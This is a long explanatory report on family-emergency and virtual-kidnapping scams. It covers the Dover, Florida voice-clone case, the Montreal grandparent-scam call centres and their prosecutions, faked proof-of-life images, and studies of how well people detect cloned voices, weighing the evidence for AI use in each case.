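Someone who believes that claim can still try the relative's workplace. This worked for Gary Schildhorn, whose case The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported. He spoke to a man he took for his son Brett, then to a calm "lawyer" and a fake court clerk, and had two hours to pay $9,000. He told AARP that he had no chance to think until the calls stopped and he was driving to the bank. He then called his daughter-in-law, who alerted Brett's work, and Brett phoned him just before he reached the bank.

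### Conflicting reports

Both Tampa stations said the call came "last Wednesday". That must have been 9 July, because the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025) lists a WFLA follow-up on Wednesday 16 July. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1217* also gives 9 July. *Florida Woman Loses $15K to AI Voice Scam Mimicking Daughter in Distress* (Truță, 2025), a post for the security company Bitdefender, dates the call to Saturday 12 July. The post also calls the grandson a nephew, so its other unsourced detail, that the driver came in a black Chevy Tahoe, needs confirmation.

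The reports probably disagree about the money because they use different currencies. In *Sharon Brightwell*, a story for the Australian site The Nightly, Budimlich writes that the lawyer asked for $23,000 and the second caller for $46,000. Those are roughly the Australian equivalents of US$15,000 and US$30,000, the figures both local stations give, but the story doesn't mention a conversion. Other details also changed as the story spread. A Chilean outlet on the OECD's list placed the fraud in England, perhaps because England also has a Dover.

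It is unclear what Brightwell saw on her screen. WFLA reported that the number "looked like her daughter's", and The Independent that it appeared to belong to Monroe. In FOX 13's version, the caller said she was using a different number because the police had her phone. These accounts may not conflict, since a number with the same area code and first few digits could look like Monroe's at a glance. FOX 13's version also makes more sense, because a call from Monroe's own number would have contradicted the claim that the police had taken her phone.

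The caller's number bears on the question of cloning. Monroe's exact number on the screen would have been a sign that the criminals knew who Brightwell's daughter was, while a similar or different number is consistent with a call to a stranger.

### Why the family blamed AI

The family reported the crime, and Hillsborough County detectives opened an investigation. The sheriff's office has not publicly established how the criminals produced the voice. FOX 13 wrote that detectives had "not publicly confirmed the use of AI" and that officials described such scams as increasingly sophisticated and harder to trace. The July 2025 coverage does not mention an arrest, a recording of the call or a test of the voice.

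The family suspected a clone mainly because Brightwell recognized the voice. "I know my daughter's cry," she told WFLA. As in the Martinez case, that is weak evidence. Monroe wrote that the voice "sounded exactly like me", but she was at work during the call and nothing in the accounts indicates that she heard it, so she was presumably repeating what her mother had told her.

The family also believed that the criminals had taken Monroe's voice from videos on Facebook or other social media. Such videos would have made cloning possible, but nobody has identified a specific one that the criminals copied. Brightwell suspected that they had researched the family online too. They may have, though someone can know a few facts about a family without searching for recordings. The Hillsborough County Sheriff's Office notes in a warning about callers who pose as police that scammers typically already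 have the victim's name, date of birth and address.

The amount the voice said slightly favors a clone. The voice in Martinez spoke only a few words, while the one in Dover described the crash, the texting, the injured woman and the missing phone. An accomplice would have had to pass as Monroe for several sentences, although sobbing would have helped to hide the differences. With a clone, the scammers could have generated the same sentences from a script. If the voice gave a sensible answer to a question from Brightwell, it was probably not a recording made in advance, but neither interview covers whether this happened.

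The two AI incident databases describe this evidence with different degrees of certainty. *Incident 1217* has "purportedly" in its title. The OECD entry describes "a near-perfect replica of the daughter's voice", though the notes beneath it summarize WFLA's follow-up as reporting only that AI was likely involved.

### The second Hillsborough call

About a week after its first report, WFLA found another woman in the county, Karen Bush, who said she had nearly fallen for the same scheme on the same day. Ground News' *Second Hillsborough County Woman Nearly Tricked Out of $15,000* carries the opening of that story. Bush had watched the report on Brightwell in disbelief. "They were so convincing," she said. It is unclear how she avoided paying, or whether she too thought she had heard her own child.

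If the same criminals made both calls, they were probably working through a list of local numbers, telling the same story and demanding the same amount. That would be some, but not strong, evidence against cloning. One accomplice who can cry convincingly could play the child in every call, whereas cloning requires a recording of each victim's own child, but a well-organized group could prepare several clones in a morning. Bush also came forward after seeing Brightwell on television, so the report may have influenced how she remembered or described her own call.

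### The six people charged in 2024

The office of Ashley Moody, then Florida's attorney general, described the earlier case in a press release, *AG Moody Announces Arrest of Six Fraudsters for Stealing Nearly $250,000*. According to the release, the six called older people, posed as their grandchildren's lawyers, and said the grandchildren were in jail for hitting a pregnant woman with a vehicle. The victims lived in seven counties, most of them in South Florida. Hillsborough was not one of them, and nobody has linked the group to the Dover call.

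| Part of the fraud | Dover, July 2025 | The group charged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The story | Daughter hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving | Grandchild hit a pregnant woman with a vehicle |
| Who asked for bail | A supposed attorney or public defender | Supposed lawyers or legal representatives |
| First payment | $15,000 in cash, in a box | Cash in a box; $8,000, $9,000 and $30,000 in three cases |
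| Collection | A driver who came to the house | Ride-share drivers who knew nothing of the fraud |
| Next demand | $30,000, because the unborn child had died | $4,000 to $18,000, because the woman had miscarried or died |
| The relative's voice | A sobbing woman whom the mother took for her daughter | No description |

Criminals can use ride-share drivers to collect cash without going near the victim. The group booked a ride, and the driver picked up the box and took it to a meeting point. The driver had no idea what was in the box and could tell the police little about who had booked the ride. Brightwell's driver may have been equally innocent. If so, the booking could be a good lead for detectives, since ride-share companies record which account ordered each trip.

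The press release also shows how much repeat demands can bring in. A victim in Palm Bay first paid $9,000. The callers then said that the woman had miscarried, that prosecutors had upgraded the charges, and that bail would cost another $18,000. Next, they said the baby's father had attacked the grandson, who had elbowed a police officer in the struggle, and they demanded another $20,000 in bail and $7,500 in court fees. The victim paid more than $54,000 in total, about five sixths of it after the first payment. In both Palm Bay and Dover, the second demand was twice the first. If Monroe hadn't texted her son, Brightwell might have gone on paying too.

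Moody's release doesn't mention AI or voice cloning. Her office had warned about the technique for years, so it would probably have publicized any cloning software that investigators found. *CONSUMER ALERT*, issued in February 2020, told Floridians that scammers could clone a voice from less than five seconds of speech, and Moody called it one of the scariest scams she had heard of in the job. A later alert, *Summer Scams Series*, covered AI voice scams again. But investigators may have had no way to tell whether the voice was cloned, since few victims record their calls.

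The office's leaflet *Scams at a Glance* (2025) cites the case in its general figures on grandparent scams and covers voice cloning under a separate heading. According to the leaflet, the caller in the ordinary version of the scam may "speak softly or make an excuse for sounding different".

The charges don't depend on AI either, so prosecutors don't have to prove how anyone produced a voice. The six face several first-degree felony charges, including an organized scheme to defraud and grand theft. In September 2026 Moody's successor, James Uthmeier, proposed legislation on phone and text scams, including those involving AI (Cowan, 2026, *Florida AG proposes tougher penalties to target scam calls and texts*). Tougher penalties could affect sentencing, but prosecutors could already bring serious charges for this fraud.

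### What a clone can replace

Scammers were using the plot of the Dover call before anyone called Brightwell, and it had worked on people who, as far as the public record shows, never heard a cloned voice. The fake lawyer and the demand for bail were both in the call to Schildhorn by early 2020, and scammers at call centers in Montreal were posing as grandchildren in trouble from 2021. The 2024 case can't prove that the plot is older than voice cloning, because cloning tools were widely available by then.

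A voice clone can play only the relative, whose part in Dover was the opening of the first call. Without a clone, an accomplice has to cry, whisper or blame a bad line, and some parents will hear a stranger and hang up. Schildhorn told his son that a wrong voice would have put him on his guard very quickly. A good clone probably keeps more people on the line past the first minute, which could be worth a lot to a group that makes hundreds of calls. Neither Florida case shows how large the gain is.

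The rest of the fraud works the same way with or without a cloned voice. Brightwell had never heard the fake lawyer or the caller who asked for $30,000, so both could use their own voices. The criminals still needed a believable reason for her to keep quiet at the bank and someone to collect the box. The Palm Bay victim, who lost more than three times as much as Brightwell, gave the money to people posing as lawyers, and the press release doesn't describe anyone imitating the grandson.

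## The Montreal call centres that posed as grandchildren, 2021 to 2024

Federal prosecutors in Vermont have charged 41 people over a grandparent scam run from call centers near Montreal. They say the scam took more than $21 million from older people in Vermont and over 40 other states between the summer of 2021 and 4 June 2024, when Canadian police raided the centers. In the callers' story, a relative was in custody after a car crash and a lawyer was asking for bail. Sharon Brightwell heard much the same story in Dover a year later. The prosecutors don't mention AI in their announcements.

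The main charges are in an indictment of 25 Canadians that became public on 4 March 2025. The IRS, whose criminal investigators worked on the case, summarizes the indictment in *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025). The alleged leaders have not had a trial, but at least three men have pleaded guilty in Vermont or in a related Pennsylvania case, two of them cash handlers and one an alleged fake lawyer. The outline of the fraud is therefore well supported, but much of what prosecutors say about particular people is still unproved.

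### The call lists

Nathanael Burris, one of the prosecutors, described in a court filing how the call centres worked, and VTDigger (2025), a Vermont news site, quoted the filing. The centres paid a few cents for each "lead", meaning the personal details of one older American to call. A manager controlled the leads and made sure the phones were ready each day. Someone also kept payroll records.

Burris later gave the court one of the lists. Donoghue, in *Grandparent scam arraignment for first defendant*, reported that the single page named 34 people in Vermont, with their addresses, ages, phone numbers and estimated incomes. The highest estimate, $300,000 to $399,999 a year, was for a 78-year-old in Killington. Police had seized hundreds of such lists. An income estimate would give a caller some idea of how much bail to ask for, whereas the callers in Martinez seem to have learned what Deborah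 Del Mastro could pay by haggling with her.

It's unclear who compiled the data. CBC News' *Grandparent scams steal millions from seniors* found no answer in the American or Canadian court documents, though police said the details could have come from data leaks or public sources.

CBC also found an earlier, very similar network in the Montreal area. Anthony David Di Rienzo allegedly ran it from 2019 until March 2021, when police arrested 15 people there and others in the United States. According to the court documents, the head of the network sent lists to separate teams every day, and the teams changed the states they called each day because they thought this made them harder to track. The later group may have done the same, as police found many of the defendants calling people in a single state, Virginia, during the June 2024 raids.

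### The grandchild and the lawyer

Two people usually worked together to persuade a victim. NBC10 Boston's *$21M stolen from hundreds of US retirees in ‘grandparent scam,' prosecutors say*, citing the indictment, describes them as a cold caller and a "closer". The cold caller pretended to be a grandchild under arrest. If the grandparent believed it, the closer took over, posed as the grandchild's attorney and arranged the payment.

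As in Dover, only the first caller had to pass for a relative. A call centre could therefore give the cold calls to anyone willing to sound upset and save its most persuasive people for the second part of the call, which brought in the money.

The callers had a script, which the group improved over time, according to the IRS's *Canadian man detained in connection with “grandparent scam” indictment* (2026). The fake attorneys used invented names, sometimes giving the same one to several victims. Reusing names may have helped investigators connect the victims.

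Other grandparent scams have worked similarly. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that managers at call centers in the Dominican Republic gave scripts to the "openers" who played grandchildren, and that staff kept a scoreboard showing which openers and closers had brought in money that day. Operators of the centers later pleaded guilty, according to the department.

To keep victims quiet, the Montreal callers who posed as attorneys often claimed the case was under a "gag order". A real gag order is a judge's instruction limiting what people may say about a case, usually in public or to the press. It would be very unusual for one to stop a grandmother from calling her grandson's parents, but most people have never seen a gag order and wouldn't know that. The callers also warned that talking could make things worse for the grandchild.

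The callers needed a story like this because they couldn't keep the victim on the phone the way Del Mastro's caller did, for most of five and a half hours. A grandparent in the Montreal scheme might have to withdraw cash and then wait at home for someone to collect it later the same day. During those hours the victim could phone the grandchild without the callers hearing, so they had to rely on the gag order to prevent it.

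Callers allegedly went back to some of the people who had paid, said the bail had gone up and asked for more, according to the indictment as reported in *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents* (2025), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. The callers referred to a victim who had handed over a lot of money as a "whale".

### How the cash reached Canada

The victims mostly paid in cash, to a collector who came to the door posing as a bail bondsman, who in the United States guarantees a defendant's bail for a fee. If no collector was near enough, the group used ride-hailing services to pick up the money, as NBC reported, or told the victim to mail it to a house that looked abandoned on real estate websites. The money then went to Canada through cash deliveries and financial transactions, some of them in cryptocurrency.

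Burris told the court that Dave Leblanc, a Florida man, and his immediate partners had personally collected between $2.5 million and $3 million. Many of the victims were in their eighties and nineties.

Stefano Zanetti ran crews of collectors from abroad. In September 2021 and again in February 2022, three men who reported to him traveled to Pittsburgh to take cash from victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Sentenced to More Than 15-and-a-Half Years in Prison* (2026). In his plea agreement, Zanetti accepted responsibility for losses of $1.5 million to $3.5 million. The department links his scheme to the call centers in the Vermont case. A Canadian police spokesman told Serre (2025), a reporter for a local Montreal paper, that one of the collectors' bosses worked from Panama. The spokesman may have meant Zanetti, whom Panama extradited.

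Collecting was probably the riskiest job. The callers worked in another country under false names, but a collector had to meet the victim in person, often near a doorbell camera or a neighbor. Before announcing the case against the 25, prosecutors in Vermont had charged nine people, seven of whom lived in the United States. Brouwer noted in the Vermont newspaper Seven Days that paid couriers in such schemes sometimes don't know whom they are working for, so arresting one doesn't always lead investigators to the people in charge.

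### Arrests, pleas and sentences

Jimmy Ylimaki was the first of the 25 to reach an American courtroom, although he was one of the two whom police failed to catch in March 2025. He had fled to Costa Rica. Prosecutors say he then read up on extradition and moved to Nicaragua, which has historically refused American requests. Nicaragua sent him to the United States anyway, and on 24 March 2026 he pleaded not guilty. *Montreal grandparent scammer who fled to Central America pleads guilty* (Lapierre, 2026) reported on 28 October that he had changed his plea to guilty.

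Some reports make Jimmy Ylimaki sound more senior than he was. Serre called him the gang's "last remaining leader", and NBC counted both fugitives among the managers. Prosecutors accuse Ricky Ylimaki of helping to manage the centers, and describe Jimmy as one of the callers who posed as attorneys. Jimmy has pleaded guilty, but the case against the alleged managers still has to be proved.

The other fugitive was Gareth West, whom prosecutors and police describe as the leader. Canadian police arrested him north of Montreal on 4 July 2025 and held him for possible extradition, according to Global News' *RCMP arrest alleged ringleader of massive $21M grandparent scam* (2025). They allege that he made more than $10 million. Serre, who reported that figure, puts the whole fraud at $30 million, which is probably the same $21 million converted to Canadian dollars.

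Police arrested seven more Canadian defendants on 7 May 2026. A grand jury had indicted them in November 2025, but the indictment stayed sealed until the arrests (IRS, *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar “grandparent scam”*, 2026).

Otmane Khalladi of Miami, whom prosecutors accuse of laundering the proceeds, missed a court hearing in December 2024 while free on a $100,000 bond. Mexico later sent him back, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Miami Man Charged in Connection with Grandparent Scam and Failure to Appear* (2026). Another of the nine earlier defendants was Jean Richard Audate of New York. The department's *Grandparent Scammer Sentenced to Federal Prison* reports that a judge in Rhode Island ordered a collector of that name, almost certainly the same man, to repay victims $867,149.

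| Defendant | Role, according to prosecutors | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Gareth West | Leader | Arrest in Quebec, July 2025; still facing extradition in March 2026 |
| Jimmy Ylimaki | Fake attorney | Guilty plea, reported October 2026 |
| The other 23 of the 25 | Various, including four managers | Still facing extradition in March 2026 |
| Seven more Canadians | Participants in the same scam | Arrests in Canada, May 2026 |
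| Otmane Khalladi | Launderer | Not guilty plea and detention, February 2026 |
| Dave Leblanc | Collector | Guilty plea; 37 months in prison |
| Stefano Zanetti | Head of collection crews | Guilty plea in Pennsylvania; 188 months in prison |
| Jean Richard Audate | Collector | 30 months in prison, in Rhode Island |

The sentences vary a lot. Burris asked for ten years for Leblanc. Leblanc's lawyer said he had played a limited part and argued for no more than 25 months. Judge William Sessions called the fraud one of the most serious he had seen as a judge, but sentenced Leblanc to 37 months. Zanetti, who led crews, got about five times as long. By Leblanc's hearing in October 2025, judges had sentenced roughly six people over the scam.

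### The evidence on AI

Prosecutors did not mention AI or altered voices when they announced the charges against the 25 in March 2025, Ylimaki's arrival in March 2026 or the new arrests that May. NPR and NBC both reported on the 14-page indictment, and neither described an allegation of voice cloning. NPR mentioned only as background that some grandparent scammers now clone voices. The technology NBC described disguised where the calls came from, and the callers also swapped SIM cards to change their numbers.

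The lack of any mention of voice cloning is stronger evidence against its use here than in the Florida case of 2024, mainly because police entered while people were making calls. CBC reports that eight defendants were making calls in one building in Pointe-Claire, a Montreal suburb. Police found another defendant in his truck with numerous cell phones and lists of older people. If the callers had been feeding scripts into cloning software, officers would have had a good chance of finding it on the computers, perhaps with recordings of the victims' real grandchildren, whereas a victim can only describe what a voice sounded like.

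Prosecutors also had a reason to mention cloning if they knew about it. When Burris asked for a long sentence for Leblanc, he called the organization "highly sophisticated", citing the payroll records and the division of roles. Evidence of cloned voices would have supported that claim better than payroll records. But Leblanc collected cash, so Burris may have had little reason to describe the calls in detail. The announcements also don't list everything police seized, and cheap cloning tools were available for at least the last year of the scheme, so someone at one of the centers could have tried them.

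The call lists are the best evidence that cloning wasn't the normal method. The reported details are all about the older person, and no description of the lists mentions grandchildren's names. A caller might not know whether the person had a grandson. Cloning would mean finding a grandson and a recording of him for every name on the list, which is much harder than saying "Grandma, it's me" and waiting for her to supply a name.

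A group like this can also make money even if nearly every call fails. The Canadian police spokesman put the number of victims at more than 600. That is about four a week across all the centers, with an average loss of around $35,000 each. Some victims surely never came forward, so the true number is probably higher. If a lead cost 50 cents and only one person in a thousand paid, the group would spend $500 on leads for each victim and take in around $35,000. Callers' time costs more than the leads, but someone who hangs up on hearing a strange voice takes up very little of it.

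If the $21 million is right, this network of a few well-run call centers, probably using ordinary voices, took about $7 million a year. That is more than the roughly $5 million that the FBI's AI chapter records for distress scams in all of 2025. The comparison is rough, because the years differ and the FBI's figure comes from victims' complaints, while the prosecutors' figure comes from an investigation.

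Some victims must have mistaken a stranger for their grandchild, as Kathie Gross seems to have done with her daughter. Their age may have made this easier, since many people in their eighties have some hearing loss and a phone line removes part of the sound. A grandparent who hears from a grandson twice a year may also not know well how he sounds when upset. A parent who speaks to a daughter every day is harder to fool, so the Montreal case is a weaker guide to calls like those in Martinez and Dover.

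The earlier Montreal network makes AI look even less necessary. If the allegations against Di Rienzo are true, the same kind of business was running from 2019, when cloning the voice of a stranger's relative was much harder than it is now. Zanetti's crews were collecting cash in Pittsburgh by September 2021. The people who built these call centres already had a working method when voice-cloning tools became cheap, and may have seen little reason to change it.

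Cloning would make more sense for someone who wanted a few large payments. A criminal with the Vermont list of 34 people could pick the five with incomes above $200,000 and spend a day finding their grandchildren's videos. Software that automated the search would make it practical to go through the whole list. There is no public evidence that the Montreal group did either.

In June 2026, while the headlines were about cloned voices, the Vermont prosecutors still didn't present AI as the main danger. Their notice on imposter scams, *Vermont U.S. Attorney’s Office Marks World Elder Abuse Awareness Day* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), covers family emergency scams without mentioning AI and includes a person coming to the house to collect cash among its warning signs.

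## Altered photos and videos sent as proof of a kidnapping

The callers in Martinez, Dover and Montreal relied on voices, and no report of those cases mentions a picture of the relative. Some criminals do send pictures, and the main official account of how they work is the FBI's notice of 5 December 2025, *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping*.

The scam usually starts with a text message. The sender claims to have kidnapped a relative, demands a ransom and often threatens serious violence if the money doesn't come immediately. The criminals then send a photo or video that seems to show the relative, made by altering pictures from social media or other public sites. Sometimes they set it to disappear after a short time so that the family can't study it.

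Criminals who send a text message don't have to imitate anyone's voice. But a text also leaves the victim free to phone the relative, unlike the call that kept Deborah Del Mastro on the line for hours, so the threats and the picture have to frighten the victim into paying first.

The FBI says that comparing these pictures closely with confirmed photos of the person often reveals mistakes, such as missing tattoos or scars and wrong body proportions. If a woman's public photos show only her face, a criminal can't know about the tattoo on her forearm, so the arm in the fake will probably be bare. The proportions can go wrong when her face is put on someone else's body.

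These mistakes are harder to spot for a father who thinks he has minutes to save his son than for an investigator with plenty of time. The picture only has to convince a family under stress. "It doesn't have to be perfect," FBI special agent Matt Horton told the Florida television station Action News Jax in *Fake photos, real fear*.

### Altered or AI-generated

The FBI's notice never mentions AI. It calls the pictures "altered", which could equally mean that someone edited them by hand.

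Much of the coverage added the claim that the scammers were using AI. Axios' *AI-generated kidnapping scams are coming, FBI warns* (2025) reported on the day of the notice that the FBI had warned of AI-generated photos and videos. TechRadar's *FBI warns of kidnapping scams as hackers turn to AI* used the term "GenAI deepfakes", meaning realistic fakes made with AI. Action News Jax also attributed the claim about AI to the FBI, but none of its quotes from Horton mentions AI. The station showed Horton mock-ups to discuss because the FBI wouldn't release real pictures from its investigations.

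The reporters were probably right that many of these criminals use AI. It is now the easiest way to make such a picture, and the FBI's own AI chapter links to the notice. In February 2026, Heith Janke, the FBI's chief in Phoenix, said that investigators could no longer trust a video as proof of life because of advances in AI (Fortune, 2026). But he was describing what AI can do, not a fake the FBI had examined. The flaws the notice describes don't prove that AI was used either, since a clumsy edit by hand can also put a head on the wrong body.

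### The photo sent to Shelby Erickson

The best-documented case is from Calgary, Canada. Deeanna Erickson, a 31-year-old woman with a developmental disability, took the wrong bus home on 6 June 2025 and disappeared. Her sister Shelby put up posters, contacted search groups and posted about her often on social media.

On 23 December, Shelby received a Facebook message from someone who claimed to have her sister, Deeanna. The sender wanted $10,000 in Bitcoin and told Shelby not to go to the police, according to Global News' *Scammer uses AI image of missing woman in attempt to extort money* (2026). The sender also said she would never see Deeanna again if she didn't pay. CTV News reported that the sender explicitly threatened to kill Deeanna. The sender included a photo of what looked like Deeanna tied up in a van.

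"I thought it was real," Shelby told Global News. She called the police right away and found out later that day that the photo was fake. Neither outlet mentions a payment. When she posted the picture online, many people told her it was obviously AI. She replied that it looks different to someone who has gone weeks without proper sleep and already fears the worst. She already knew it was fake when she posted it, so the commenters may have known what to look for.

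Tom Keenan, a professor at the University of Calgary, examined the picture and found no EXIF data (details such as the date and camera model that a camera normally stores in a photo file), according to SeekYourSounds' *AI-generated hostage image targets family of missing Calgary woman*. This is weak evidence of a fake, because social media sites commonly strip that data from genuine photos too. Keenan also thought the scammer had studied the missing-person posters to get details such as the color of Deeanna's clothes right. Anyone who had seen a poster could have copied the clothes, so the match doesn't show that the photo was real, though a relative might take it as a sign that it was.

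The strongest evidence that nobody was holding Deeanna came four months later. According to an update to GetPodcast's *The Disappearance of Deeanna Erickson* (2026), Calgary police confirmed the discovery of her remains on 16 April 2026 and said they did not consider her death criminal.

That makes it very likely that the photo was fabricated, but it doesn't establish that AI produced it. The reports all call it AI-generated, but none identifies the software or describes a test that would rule out editing by hand. AI is still the best explanation, because a current image generator can put a woman from a poster into a van with little effort, and a scammer asking a stranger for $10,000 had no reason to edit the photo by hand.

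### The video call in Indore

In February 2026, a family in the Indian city of Indore paid a ransom after a video call that seemed to show their son. The tenth-grade student had left for a coaching class on 2 February, after a scolding at home, and hadn't come back. The family posted his photo and a phone number on social media and reported him missing.

The parents received a video call the next day, according to Free Press Journal's *Indore News* (2026). The caller, who had partly hidden his face, showed them a captive boy who looked like their son, made stabbing gestures with a knife and threatened to kill the boy. They paid 102,000 rupees, roughly US$1,100. On 4 February their son, who had gone to a temple, contacted a friend, and the family learned that he was safe.

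An Indian Express report, reposted as Times of Ahmedabad's *Deepfake video call scam in Indore tricks family into fake kidnapping panic* (2026), differs on some points. It says the call came on the evening of the disappearance and the boy came home on his own. The two accounts match on the online appeal, the video call and the payment.

Police were unsure whether the criminals had used a deepfake. The Free Press Journal reported that police believed they "may" have, while the Indian Express wrote that police had strong reasons to think so. The boy was at a temple, so his parents saw either a manipulated video or a different boy. Neither report mentions a recording of the call or says whether the boy on the screen answered them. The parents were terrified and looking at a phone, so they might have mistaken another boy with his head down, such as an accomplice's son, for their own.

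Even so, the evidence that AI was used is stronger in the Indore case than in the Martinez case. Nobody has found a recording of Sarah Del Mastro that criminals could have copied, but the Indore family had published their son's photo shortly before the call, and software that animates a single photo was easy to get by then.

Investigators later found that the caller had used a VPN, which disguises an internet user's location, to display a British number. The SIM card came from the state of Haryana, and someone withdrew the money from an ATM in Bihar, according to Free Press Journal's *Indore DeepFake Scam* (2026). Police suspected a local accomplice because the call came so soon after the family's post, but a person anywhere could have seen the post and called the number in it.

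In October 2024, a criminal group abroad sent parents a video that appeared to show their daughter, who was traveling in South Korea, held captive and begging for help. South Korean police said the group had synthesized her face with deepfake technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *‘I Kidnapped Your Daughter’... Beware of Kidnapping Scams Using Deepfake*. The parents contacted their consulate and the Korean police, and lost nothing.

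### Real pictures of people nobody had kidnapped

A family can also receive a genuine photo or video of a relative who is not a hostage. In April 2023, parents in China received a video of their 19-year-old daughter, who was in Singapore, with torn clothes and tied hands. The Singapore Police Force (2023) reported that officers found her within six hours and determined that she was a scam victim herself.

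Months later, the family of a 17-year-old Chinese exchange student in Utah paid $80,000 after receiving a ransom note and a photo that seemed to show him held captive. Fortune (2024) reported that police found him safe in a tent. He had believed that his family was in danger and that he needed to isolate himself.

Neither account mentions AI, and the scammers had probably manipulated the students into posing. Parents who checked such a picture for scars and tattoos would have found them all in the right places. The FBI's list of flaws can expose a fake, but a picture without those flaws doesn't prove a kidnapping.

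In August 2026, a student in Uttar Pradesh, India, used AI-generated images of injuries to fake his own kidnapping and get his father to cover his gaming debts, according to the OECD's *Indian Teen Uses AI-Generated Images to Fake Kidnapping for Ransom* (2026). The summary of the case is also AI-generated, so some details may be wrong.

### The danger to families of missing people

The families in Calgary and Indore were looking for relatives who really were missing, so they couldn't expose the fraud by phoning the relative, as Del Mastro eventually did. Their public appeals had also given criminals a photo, the circumstances of the disappearance and a way to get in touch. Most importantly, the appeals revealed that the families didn't know where their relatives were.

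Scammers exploited families' public appeals for missing relatives before AI pictures were common. The FBI's May 2021 notice, *Scammers Target Families Who Post Missing Persons on Social Media*, described demands of $5,000 to $10,000 from people who had never had contact with the missing person. It added that usually "offenders do not offer proof of life". In one case from 2018, a scammer pretended over the phone to be a missing 18-year-old and claimed to have been drugged and taken to another state. The real 18-year-old later turned up unharmed.

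The $10,000 demand in Calgary is in the same range, whether Shelby meant Canadian or US dollars, but the photo was new. By its December 2025 notice, the FBI was treating fake proof of life as a normal step in virtual kidnappings. Cheap image tools probably explain much of the change, although the two notices aren't strictly comparable because the later one covers virtual kidnappings in general.

Traffickers sent AI-made proof of life to relatives of an Ecuadorian migrant who had died, then got $12,000 from them, according to IHRO World's *Migrant traffickers used artificial intelligence to scam an Ecuadorian family*. An organization helping to look for her had published her photo and her relatives' details. ALnavío described what seems to be the same case, in which the woman's photo was laid over a moving face so that her eyes moved and she appeared to speak. The family had asked for proof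 other than photos because they knew photos could be altered.

Leonard VanWoudenberg, a Calgary detective, told Global News there is "a good chance" that criminals will contact a missing person's family, but he gave no figures. Most missing people turn up fairly soon. Calgary police took 4,301 missing person reports in the first eleven months of 2025, and only 16 of those cases were still open. A scammer therefore usually has to act quickly, as the caller in Indore did, or choose one of the few families who have been searching for months.

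Many of these criminals send no picture. In August 2026, a man in the Indian city of Bhopal reported his daughter missing and then got a call from a stranger, who said she was safe at a hotel and asked for 25,000 rupees to bring her back. The family told the police, who traced the call to a fraudster outside the state, Free Press Journal reported. The girl was later found dead near her home.

The disappearance of Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the American television host Savannah Guthrie, also attracted impostors. She vanished from her home in Tucson, Arizona, on 1 February 2026, and her children posted videos asking her kidnapper for proof that she was alive. Savannah Guthrie said in her video that "voices and images are easily manipulated". In the first week, police had not reported receiving any deepfakes of Nancy Guthrie, according to Fortune.

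Derrick Callella, a Californian who had been following the case, used only text. After the family's appeal, he texted them to ask about a Bitcoin payment. Investigators traced the number to him through an internet calling app, and he admitted taking the family's contact details from a website, FOX 5 Atlanta's *Nancy Guthrie* reported. He pleaded guilty to two counts of harassment and received five years' probation, according to *Nancy Guthrie Case* (Ray, 2026).

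### Pictures and voices as evidence

A photo that stays on the phone is much better evidence than a voice on a call. Shelby Erickson could show hers to the police, a professor and the public, and anyone can still compare it with real photos of her sister, whereas Del Mastro has only her memory of a few seconds of sound. But a video call leaves no more evidence than a voice call unless someone records it, and a disappearing photo can be just as hard to examine later, which is why the FBI recommends taking a screenshot.

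Families are also better at checking a picture than a voice, because they can compare it with specific details. A mother can say which arm her daughter's scar is on, but she can't easily say what a copy of her daughter's voice would get wrong, even if she is certain that she knows the voice.

The most useful details for checking a photo or video are ones that have never appeared online. A scar that shows in every profile photo is a poor test because a criminal can copy it. Better software will probably stop getting proportions wrong, but it can't reproduce a hidden tattoo unless the criminals have a picture of it or know about it.

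## Tests of voice-cloning products and of people's ability to spot a clone

Without recordings of the calls to Deborah Del Mastro and Sharon Brightwell, nobody can check whether the voices they heard were cloned. But researchers have tested what cloning software can do and how often it fools people, and their results make a clone a realistic explanation for both calls. Most of the listeners in these tests, though, were calm and heard only strangers' voices.

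### How a voice clone is made

A developer first trains a model on recordings of many speakers so that it can produce a wide range of voices. The model then needs only a short sample to copy one person's voice. According to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), an encoder reduces the sample to a compact description of what is distinctive about the voice, and a decoder applies that description to new speech. The sample doesn't have to include the words the clone will speak, because the model can already pronounce them.

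A criminal can type "Mom, I'm so sorry," and the software reads it out in the daughter's voice. Alternatively, an accomplice can record the line, and the software replaces the accomplice's voice with the daughter's. This second method, called voice conversion, can keep much of the accomplice's timing and emotion, which could matter if the caller is supposed to be sobbing.

A criminal can play a prepared clip during a call but can't use it to answer questions. A conversation requires software that converts the caller's speech into the cloned voice as he talks. Justin Brookman, technology policy director of the nonprofit Consumer Reports, told a Senate subcommittee that this is now possible (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025).

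The short clips in Martinez and the longer story in Dover could have been prepared in advance. The Montreal callers had to talk with grandparents who might interrupt or ask which grandson was calling, so they would have needed to convert their voices live.

Consumer Reports collected accounts of scam calls from its members in 2024. A Massachusetts member with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work described a "nephew" who knew family details and pleaded with the member not to call his father, which sounds like a live conversation. When an Indiana member doubted a caller's story, the caller offered to let "Nate" say a few words, which fits a prepared clip. Both members thought the voice was a very good likeness, but neither account includes any other evidence of AI.

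### The claim that a few seconds are enough

News reports often say that scammers need only a few seconds of audio. Landes's *AI Scammers Clone Daughter's Voice, Mother Wires $5,400 in Fake Kidnapping* attributes the claim to Erin West, the campaigner who commented on the Martinez case. A researcher interviewed on the podcast Across Acoustics said three to ten seconds can be enough and the results are "pretty good".

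*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* repeats a more precise claim, that three seconds of audio can produce an 85% match to the original voice. The figure probably comes from McAfee, which sells security software. It may be a similarity score calculated by software, which would be a poor guide to how the clone would sound to a parent. It doesn't mean that 85% of listeners took the clone for the real speaker.

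The best measured support comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025). The researchers used a commercial ElevenLabs product to clone the voices of 220 people from each person's recorded responses to two prompts. The responses were probably single sentences read aloud, about ten seconds of speech in all. Listeners usually took a clone for the person it copied.

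About ten seconds of audio can be enough to clone a voice, at least when the person speaks clearly into a microphone. A clip from a family video may have music or other people talking over it.

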